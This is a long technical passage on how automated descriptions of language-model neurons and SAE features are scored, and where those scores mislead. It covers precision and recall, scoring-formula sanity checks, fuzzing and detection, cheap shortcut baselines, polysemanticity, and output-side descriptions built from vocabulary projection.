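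Two measures show what is wrong with the description. Precision is the share of the tokens it predicts to be active that really are active. Recall is the share of the active tokens that it predicts. A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The table compares the test set with a million tokens of ordinary text, using made-up counts and treating the neuron as simply on or off:

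| | Test set | Ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 64 | 20,000 |
| Numbers in Bible references | 60 | 400 |
| Recall of "numbers" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision of "numbers" | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.14 |

In ordinary text, 98% of the tokens that the description predicts to be active are inactive. The description still scores 0.97 because the test set has only four tokens on which it can fail. The random excerpts penalise a description such as "common words", which predicts activity almost everywhere, but they rarely contain the inactive tokens that a moderately broad description would wrongly predict to be active.

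*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, makes the same point about OpenAI's scores. If a neuron is active only on "2000", the description "2000 and 2001" is half wrong. A test with five random texts reveals the error only if one of them contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the test has about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) of revealing the error.

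A broad description can miss what a feature responds to. One dictionary feature on Neuronpedia was described as being about web development instructions, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written from that description did not activate it at all. The feature responds to the programming language Dart, and texts written from a description that named Dart activated it strongly.

### Precision and recall of OpenAI's best descriptions

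Huang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. They randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

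Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So about a third of the strings that fit a description did not activate its neuron, and the descriptions missed half of the strings that activated the neurons. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" but active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to "color-related words", was inactive on "magenta".

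The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, and its correlation with OpenAI's score was −0.1. This correlation is limited evidence against OpenAI's score, because all 300 of OpenAI's scores fell in the narrow range between 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as active, so some of the missed strings may have activated the neuron only weakly, whereas OpenAI's explainer had received only the five excerpts with the strongest activations.

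Vague wording makes any such test harder. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". For example, "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or just pizza ingredients, and the description's precision depends on which meaning the reader chooses. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, but someone using the database has to interpret the phrase.

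### Which formulas detect a wrong description

Even with a good sample of texts, some formulas produce scores that barely change when a description is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 formulas with two sanity checks. Both start from a list of inputs that contain the correct concept for a neuron. The missing-labels test removes about half of these inputs at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad. A formula passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons, both real and simulated, in both tests.

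| Result | Formulas |
| --- | --- |
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Fail the extra-labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, area under the ROC curve (AUC), correlation on top and random inputs |
| Fail the missing-labels test | Precision, difference in mean activation, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman rank correlation |

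The results for the remaining two formulas were inconclusive.

The result for correlation depends on how the inputs are sampled. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly, adding extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of real neurons. When half the inputs were top activations, adding them lowered it for only 60%. Transluce's test set has an even larger share of top activations, at 20 of 25 excerpts.

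Most failures happen because many neurons are rarely active. Balanced accuracy, for example, averages the share of active tokens that a description correctly predicts and the share of inactive tokens that it correctly rejects. In the million tokens of ordinary text above, the description "numbers" predicts every active token and rejects 98% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99. Its 19,600 false predictions barely lower the score because there are 999,600 inactive tokens.

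Several earlier evaluations have these weaknesses. Asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top images measures only recall. MAIA compares average activations on matching and neutral images, which is close to measuring the difference in mean activation, a metric that penalizes overly narrow descriptions too little.

Tests that generate new inputs from a description, such as SAGE's generative accuracy, are lenient in the same way, but they are good at rejecting false labels. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) inferred two labels for one image neuron from the images that activated it most, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from the first label activated the neuron strongly 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second.

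Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the sanity checks is a minimum requirement. They also tested how well each formula ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons whose concepts were known, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier. Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on top-activating and random inputs scored 0.66.

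### Detection and fuzzing

A uniform sample needs many texts to contain enough activity to measure, and simulation takes a lot of compute. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed tests that need less compute and treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a language model reads a description and a whole text, and judges whether the text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

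In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that do not. They took ten activating texts from each tenth of the activation range, so the score did not depend only on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Each of the two scoring methods used at most a fifth as many tokens as simulation.

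They compared the scores for 800 descriptions of dictionary features, and for a smaller set they also had people rate how well each description fitted its texts. These are the rank correlations:

| Score | With simulation | With human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |

Fuzzing scores agree better with simulation scores because both depend on finding the right tokens. The methods can still disagree. One description, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a correctly marked link is easy, but the simulator also had to predict which parts of the link would be active. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the active words, such as "is", but included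 too little about the sentences in which they are active.

Random non-activating texts are a weak test of a description's precision. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text rarely contains the word a feature responds to, even in the wrong context. They suggest choosing non-activating texts that activate similar features.

Yes-or-no tests also ignore how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tried them on 80 artificial features with strong, medium and zero activations. Each feature had a correct description and a false one that swapped strong and medium. Both descriptions identify the same texts as activating the feature, and the correct one often didn't score higher on these tests.

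*FADE* (2025) responds to such conflicts by reporting four scores instead of one. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) adopts these scores and explains how they work. Clarity tests whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts do. For responsiveness and purity, a model rates how well existing texts match the description, and purity measures how well the description separates activating from non-activating texts. Faithfulness tests whether steering the feature produces text that matches the description. Separate scores make errors easier to diagnose. For instance, low clarity with high responsiveness suggests that the description is too broad.

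### Scores that change with the sample

A description's score is a poor guide to one neuron if using another set of texts would change the score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben and colleagues, measured how much scores changed for about 250 dictionary features in each of two language models. They recalculated the scores after changing the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer or the wording of the description.

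The repeatability of scores can be measured by the share of their variation that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 means fully repeatable and 0 means not at all. For simulation, the reported share was 0.86 and 0.93 in the two models when only the wording changed, so the simulator responded to meaning more than phrasing. When the random draw changed, the share was slightly below zero in both models, and the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as chance would predict.

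Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual features. In the smaller model, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections. This matters to anyone who picks out a few units by score, because individual scores can be unstable even when the average is fairly stable.

Transluce's scores may be more repeatable, because Choi and colleagues found only a small difference between validation and test scores. Both sets consist mostly of the top activations from very large text collections, so they differ less by chance. Neither set includes near misses, so the scores still don't measure how well a description handles them.

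### Scores without a description

Chen tested how well one can score while ignoring the description altogether, by using only the way the researchers built the test. Three simple rules did surprisingly well:

| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing tests, GPT-2 Small | Count the marked tokens | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia text snippets, GPT-2 Small | Predict activity on the middle token | 0.732 | 0.478 |
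| OpenAI's data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first row gives balanced accuracy, and the other rows give correlations. The language-model score in the second row covers 49 of the features. The counting rule works because the software put more marks on the non-activating texts, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 on the activating ones. The rule has to be given the number of marks on the non-activating texts, but a version that infers this from the marks alone still scored about 0.90. The second rule works because Neuronpedia cuts its snippets around the strongest token, so 91% of them peak in the middle. The third works because OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts first.

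A scorer can do well without these cues, and GPT-4 did not receive the file order. To test whether scorers use the description, Chen swapped the descriptions between features. On new excerpts cut at random positions, the commercial model Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the swapped ones. On OpenAI's neurons, it scored 0.197 and 0.017. A Llama scorer's accuracy on the fuzzing tests also barely changed when both kinds of text were given similar marks.

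Chen concludes that the level of a score on these data is weak evidence about a description, but has not shown that published rankings of features are wrong. A fuzzing score of 0.84, for example, is below the 0.97 that a rule gets by counting marks. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best such rule next to the model's, along with the part of a simulation score that comes from ranking tokens within a text. The rest of the simulation score comes from predicting which texts have high activation overall, and a description that gives only the right general topic can be enough for that.

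### A simulator that learns its own reading

Transluce's simulator uses the description it is given. The five candidate descriptions of L31/N8883 scored between 0.01 and 0.86 on the same excerpts, and only their wording can explain the difference. It is still unclear whether the simulator interprets the wording as a person would.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could teach the simulator patterns that people cannot interpret. For example, if the explainer often wrote "specific terms" for neurons that respond to the last tokens of names, the simulator could learn to predict activity on those tokens whenever it reads that phrase. The phrase would then score well, but a person reading it would learn nothing about names. Transluce trained its second simulator and its fine-tuned explainers on top-scoring descriptions, which could reinforce such patterns.

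The automated descriptions also scored higher than the human expert's with the larger Llama simulator, which had not been fine-tuned in this way. Learned phrasing is therefore unlikely to be the only reason they scored higher, although the fine-tuned simulator was used to select them.

The correlation between human and automated scores is weaker evidence. It shows that the scores agree about which neurons are hard to describe, which could happen even if the simulator misread some phrases. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee agreement with human preferences.

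The 0.60 correlation with human ratings that Paulo and colleagues found is reassuring about simulators that work from a prompt, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuned ones. A more direct test would compare the simulator's predicted activations with those people predict from Transluce's descriptions. Choi and colleagues suggest training future simulators on such data. After pilot use of Monitor, they also called for a score based on precision, because people steering a model need to know in which related contexts a neuron is not relevant.

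### High scores for untrained networks

A description can be accurate without revealing anything that the subject model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies with random weights, which cannot do anything useful with language. Llama-3.1-70B then described 100 features per SAE and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

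The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance.

Random networks may score so well because random weights still turn the same token into similar activations each time. A feature can therefore respond to one particular word, such as "bank", which makes it easy to describe and score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected of more abstract features, while in random models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

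Their result means that a high average score is not evidence of complex or learned features, and they recommend including a random network as a baseline. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The SAE itself does have to be trained to score well. Paulo and colleagues found that features of an SAE with random weights had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, close to chance, compared with 0.76 for a trained one.

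### Scores for effects on the output

All the scores so far, apart from faithfulness, concern what activates a unit. Huang and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should output 2001.

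Similar tests covered unit conversion, number comparison, verb tense and capital cities. Neurons selected by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly selected ones, except in tasks with numbers, where they changed it somewhat more often. Neurons selected by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words changed it far more often in every task. So the layers contained neurons that affected the answers, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

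One reason may be that the information is spread over many neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as predicted. Even in the first layer, where the effects were most concentrated, they needed hundreds of neurons. These results come from one older model. In Llama, Arora and colleagues later changed answers about state capitals by scaling the activation of a single neuron, L23/N8079-.

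Paulo and colleagues instead score a description written specifically for a feature's effect. Their intervention score is the average of

log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | normal text),

where p is the probability a language model gives the description after reading what the subject model wrote. A positive score means that steering the feature made the description more probable. Very strong steering can make the model repeat the same few words, which would be easy to describe, so they compare features only at equal strengths of steering.

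Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. A feature can therefore score low on a test based on its inputs even when its effect on the model's output is easy to describe.

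## Neurons with several meanings and activations below the maximum

A one-sentence description can be true of a neuron only if the inputs that activate it have something in common that a person can put into words. When a description fits only some of those inputs, it is often hard to tell whether the neuron responds to several unrelated things, the explainer missed the one thing it responds to, or some of its activity is noise.

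### Cupcakes, coasts and Bibles

The image neuron for dog faces and cupcakes, whose description from MILAN left out the cupcakes, seems more likely to detect one visual pattern with no everyday name than to have two meanings. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* calls the two objects perceptually similar, so the pattern may be something like dark spots on a pale round shape. The neuron for vertical rails is a similar case, because Network Dissection's list of concepts had no label for it. Testing the first neuron on a picture of a pale bowling ball with three dark holes would help to settle the question.

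*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a model's concepts need not match human categories, so the number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on who counts them. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons in their scene classifier by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

Transluce's neuron for West Coast places and "east" has two meanings, one for each polarity. The positive texts include a timestamp ending in "-0500", the offset for US Eastern Standard Time. Separate descriptions suit the two meanings well, because a combined one, "west or east", would omit that they move the activation in opposite directions. Choi and colleagues title the example "West/East coast", but all four negative texts are about the Pacific Northwest, so it is unclear whether the neuron would respond to other West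 Coast places, such as Los Angeles.

In the hardest case, Choi and colleagues found that a group of neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on text with no biblical content. They suggest superposition as a possible cause. If they are right, no short phrase would fully describe these neurons, which is one argument for describing dictionary features instead. The explainer may also have missed the real pattern. If most of the exemplars were verse references such as "John 3:16", a neuron that responds to pairs of numbers could get a description about the Bible. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Transluce's later experiments, switching off such neurons changed how well Llama compared 9.8 with 9.11.

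### How strong exemplars hide a second meaning

The 10 to 20 exemplars in Transluce's prompts can omit a neuron's second meaning because it produces weaker activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 10 on 1,000 excerpts about chess and about 6 on 50,000 excerpts about cooking. The top 100 excerpts will all be about chess, although cooking accounts for 97% of the neuron's total activity.

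A second meaning can also be too rare among the top texts for an explainer to notice it. If one in ten of those texts is about cooking, a random selection of 15 will contain at most one cooking text 55% of the time, and the explainer may treat a single text as an exception.

The simulation score is a weak safeguard, because most of its test excerpts also come from the neuron's top activations. Even when both meanings are equally common in the test set, a description can omit one and score well. If we treat the neuron as either on or off and assume that active tokens are rare, a description that correctly predicts all the chess tokens but none of the cooking tokens has a correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71. That is higher than the 0.61 average for the automated descriptions that Choi and colleagues compared with a human expert's.

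This makes it risky to infer how many meanings a neuron has from its score. Choi and colleagues do not explain why the scores in some layers of Llama have two peaks. Polysemantic neurons may not account for the whole lower peak, since some neurons there may have a single meaning that is hard to put into words. Some neurons in the upper peak may also have a second meaning that nobody has noticed.

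### The interpretability illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the texts researchers use. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model that converts sentences into vectors, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron.

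The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between collections of text. On a question-and-answer website, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one collection would have reached a clear and confident description of the neuron, but that description would have been different for each collection.

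Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions in BERT's vector space, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences was not evidence that the neuron itself was a special unit.

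Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The collections occupy different regions of the vector space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ from one collection to the next. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the extreme sentences within a collection tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Finally, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Some meanings did hold across collections. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

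The result for random directions may not apply to Llama's neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of BERT's final output, whereas Llama's neurons are in the middle of MLP blocks, where single coordinates are more likely to be meaningful. The dependence on the dataset is a more general problem. Transluce used both chats and web pages, which helps, but ranked them together, so if a neuron's strongest activations all come from chats, its description will not cover what it does on web pages. Separate rankings would reveal such differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

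### What neurons do at moderate activations

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured how much the top inputs matter. The study set each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. It then added up the size of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
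| --- | --- |
| 15 images (0.03%), as in MILAN | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as an average image, but they are too few to account for much of what the neuron does. The other images can be quite different. For example, neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, but to different kinds at different levels.

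Some weak activity has no meaning. La Rosa and colleagues found a separate three-concept formula for each of five ranges of a neuron's activation. In the lowest range, 93% of the neurons in one network had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", the kind that the same method returned for untrained networks. The share was 37% in the next range and close to zero above that. Noise is therefore a good explanation for activity near zero but a poor one for activity in the middle ranges.

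After inspecting 128 neurons by hand, they judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range of activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective. One likely reason the figure is higher than Mu and Andreas's 31% is that five formulas together contain up to 15 concepts, which gives more chances to find two that are unrelated.

Descriptions of Llama's neurons have the same problem. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the range they had described. They acknowledge, for example, that their descriptions of neurons with high attribution, meaning a large estimated contribution to a particular output, may not cover the texts involved. They don't say how often this happens. In Monitor, a neuron can therefore matter to an answer even though its description is about texts that activate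 it much more strongly.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tried to use such ranges to control a model. They found that a unit's typical activation often differed between articles on different subjects. Suppressing a unit only within the range typical of one subject harmed the model's performance on other subjects less than suppressing it entirely, by up to 14 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B. Their units are coordinates of each layer's output, so the result is only indirect evidence about MLP neurons.

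### Several descriptions for one neuron

One way to describe a neuron with several meanings is to write several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. A language model then writes new texts from each description. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance.

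| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 XL, taken from other neurons at random | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single descriptions of the same GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.64, about the same as PRISM's average. The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored much higher, but even the best of five random descriptions scored 0.65. PRISM's average for Llama was close to chance, so most of the five descriptions probably do not identify real meanings. PRISM always makes five clusters, even for a neuron that responds to only one thing.

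*NeuronScope*, published in January 2026, lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o writes several long explanations of a neuron's top texts, then splits them into sentences that each state one condition, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'." A clustering program groups sentences with similar meanings and keeps the most typical one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each kept sentence in up to five rounds of eight candidates, and a simulator picks the highest-scoring candidate.

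NeuronScope sorts the explainer's sentences, while PRISM sorts the texts themselves. NeuronScope may therefore count one idea as several meanings if GPT-4o phrases it in several ways.

The researchers tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models:

| Model | Average descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
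| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Choosing the best of up to 40 candidates should raise the scores somewhat. More importantly, both columns of scores are for neurons that NeuronScope had already split into several meanings, so the gain is evidence for rewriting and not for splitting. The paper compares its descriptions with single descriptions written by Transluce's method only by printing five pairs side by side, without scores.

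The single description is better in one of those pairs, for neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama. It covers names of particular US cities, often near a mention of a university, and lists Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater, Orono and others, all of them college towns. NeuronScope replaced it with three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Rolla is itself a college town in Missouri, so the three descriptions give one meaning at three levels of generality, and the broadest would predict activity on "Paris".

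Neuron 8893 in the same layer ended up with six descriptions, all about program code. One mentions empty or oddly placed double curly brackets, which are probably the marks the researchers put around active tokens. The pipeline dropped GPT-4o's suggestion that the neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute", although this was the suggestion most likely to be a separate meaning.

### The price of a longer description

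Adding alternatives to a description almost always improves its fit to the texts used to write it. A description that listed every one of those texts would fit them perfectly but wouldn't help predict the neuron's activations on new text. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can artificially raise the overlap score, and Mu and Andreas found little further improvement beyond ten concepts.

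Testing on new inputs shows whether a longer description is worthwhile. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes each neuron with up to ten weighted concepts. On unseen images, its better version reached an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of ResNet-50's neurons, compared with 0.09 for MILAN's single phrases, so the additional concepts captured real activity. The weights also show which concepts matter most, while "A or B or C" treats all three equally. But when the researchers put the predicted activations back into the network, the average score was only 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect replacement.

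Long descriptions are more of a problem for some uses than for others. Someone searching for neurons that respond to cupcakes needs the word "cupcakes" in the description, and someone looking at a neuron's activity on one prompt can often tell which alternative applies. But when a description is used as a claim about what a model represents, each alternative makes it harder to refute, because more kinds of evidence are compatible with it. An extra alternative is worth including if it correctly predicts activity that the rest of the description does not. "Cupcakes" would pass this test for MILAN's neuron, while "Rolla" adds nothing to "college towns".

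## What excites a neuron and what the neuron does to the output

Neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B is active where the next word could plausibly be "today" or "nowadays", and it makes the model more likely to write "these". Gerstner and Schütze attribute this connection to the phrase "these days". For example, the neuron activates on a text about social media tools that "come and go at the drop of a hat", which could naturally continue with "these days".

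An accurate input-side description of this neuron might be "statements about present times", and an accurate output-side description might be "promotes the word 'these'". Someone who read only the input-side description and amplified the neuron to make OLMo write about current affairs would probably get a lot of "these" instead. Transluce's database contains only input-side descriptions, so choosing neurons for steering from it carries the same risk.

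### Reading words from an output vector

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Vocabulary projection applies these final steps to a neuron's output vector v alone:

scores = W_U · LayerNorm(v).

When its activation is positive, the neuron directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. A negative activation reverses these effects.

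Suppose a toy model has a stream of two numbers, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalisation. The stream is (1, −1), and a neuron in the last layer has the output vector (1, 1):

| Token | Row of W_U | Projection | Probability with neuron off | With activation +1 | With activation −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| year | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| campaign | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
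| soup | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With the neuron off, "year" has a score of 1 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 1. An activation of +1 adds the projection of 3 to that score, which makes "year" the most likely token. "Campaign" loses most of its probability even though its score stays at 2, because the probabilities must add up to 1. An activation of −1 makes "soup" about three times as likely, but "campaign" is still far more likely. The projection shows which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers, but the model's output also depends on what else is in the stream.

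Researchers can also get such a list by amplifying the neuron. They run the model on random prompts, run the same prompts again with the neuron's activation fixed at a high value, and average the change in each token's score. In the toy model, this gives the same ranking as the projection because nothing comes between the neuron and the output. In a real model, later layers process the altered stream, so the two lists can differ. With either method, an explainer then turns the list of tokens into a phrase.

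### Exemplars compared with output tokens

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions from both methods, which they call VocabProj and TokenChange, with descriptions written from exemplars. They sampled 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 9,600 dictionary features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small. For the neurons, they also tested Transluce's published descriptions.

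In their input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the unit's activation fixed at each of four values. The researchers did the same with two other units chosen at random. A judge model then read the description and tried to pick which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

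These are the percentages of descriptions that passed, for Llama's neurons and for features of Gemma's residual stream:

| Evidence given to the explainer | Neurons, input | Neurons, output | Features, input | Features, output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exemplars | 85.6 | 36.9 | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| Exemplars, Transluce's method | 89.8 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
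| Amplification | 74.0 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| All three in one prompt | 86.2 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Three separate descriptions, joined | 84.9 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 66.9 |

Transluce's descriptions did best on the input test for neurons but beat guessing by only about six points on the output test. Even the best output-side descriptions of neurons failed more than half the time.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining input-side and output-side evidence gives the best descriptions, which holds for the Gemma features but not for the neurons. For the features, using all three kinds of evidence raised both scores by 8 to 10 points over the best single kind. For the neurons, no combination beat Transluce's descriptions on inputs or vocabulary projection on outputs.

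The output scores may be low partly because each MLP layer changes the stream only gradually, which makes its units harder to steer. The test's design may also lower them. Two of the four fixed activations were positive and two were negative, so half the texts showed the effect of the opposite polarity, and a description of what a Llama neuron promotes when positive would not fit them. The input test, by contrast, is lenient. It includes no near misses, and a meaningless description would pass about half the time because a neuron nearly always has some activation.

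For 100 Gemma features, the researchers also read pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests, one from exemplars (the input side) and one from vocabulary projection (the output side). They judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, in another 23% the two were complementary, and in 13% they had no clear relation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the paper, gives an example of complementary descriptions. One feature is active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "day", "month" and "year". Together these suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "election year", which would not be clear from either description alone.

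Output-side methods also take much less computation, because they don't require searching a large collection of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP features in Gemma-2 2B, vocabulary projection takes about 140 times less computation than a search through 25,000 short texts, and amplification about 390 times less.

The lists of tokens can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some dictionary features are called "dead" because no text in a collection activates them. The researchers built prompts from the output-side tokens and descriptions, and these activated 62% of a sample of dead features in Gemma's residual stream and 9% of those in its MLP layers. Many of the prompts that worked were just the marker that opens every text, followed by a single token.

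### Comparing a neuron's input and output weights

Without using any text, Gerstner and Schütze measured how closely a neuron's input and output are related. They took the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and its two input vectors, the gate vector w₁ and the linear vector w₂. A neuron whose output vector is similar to w₂ tends to add more of what it detects (enrichment), and one whose output vector points roughly opposite to w₂ tends to remove it (depletion).

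In all 12 models examined, including Llama-3.1-8B, the median similarity between w₂ and the output vector was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, with a similarity of at least 0.5 in absolute value. The share rose to half in layers 7 to 11, and most of these neurons were enriching.

An input-side description is therefore a reasonable first guess at the output of many neurons in the early-middle layers, but in the last layers the guess is more likely to have the wrong sign. Even an enriching neuron rarely writes exactly what it reads. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it may add a related concept, such as Dublin when it detects Ireland, but they had not yet tested this by ablation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found a similar mismatch in an older, ungated model,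 where almost all of the most frequently active neurons had input and output weights in nearly opposite directions.

Weights can also reveal behaviour that a search for exemplars would miss. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's activating texts by the signs of both w₁·z and w₂·z, which gives four groups instead of the two given by the sign of the activation. One example is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo, the neuron whose small activations turned out to matter. Its output vector closely matches the direction of the token "again", and both of its input vectors match the opposite direction.

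When both dot products are positive, the neuron's strongest activations have no obvious pattern. One is on "door" and the next on the last two letters of "volcanoes". When both are negative, the gate lets through a small negative number, and multiplying it by the negative w₂·z gives a small positive activation. The top texts in this group are easy to understand, because "again" is often the correct next word, for example after "once". The neuron makes "again" more likely in these cases.

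A method that ranks texts by activation alone, as Transluce's does, would have given the explainer only the confusing group of texts. Vocabulary projection would have immediately shown that the neuron promotes "again", but not when it does so.

### Input-side descriptions from weights

Vocabulary projection can also describe the input side of a neuron, because it works on the neuron's input vectors too. Avrahamy and colleagues used it this way in ROTATE, a method they published in April 2026. ROTATE addresses a weakness of ordinary vocabulary projection: the token list for a polysemantic neuron can mix several meanings or show only the strongest.

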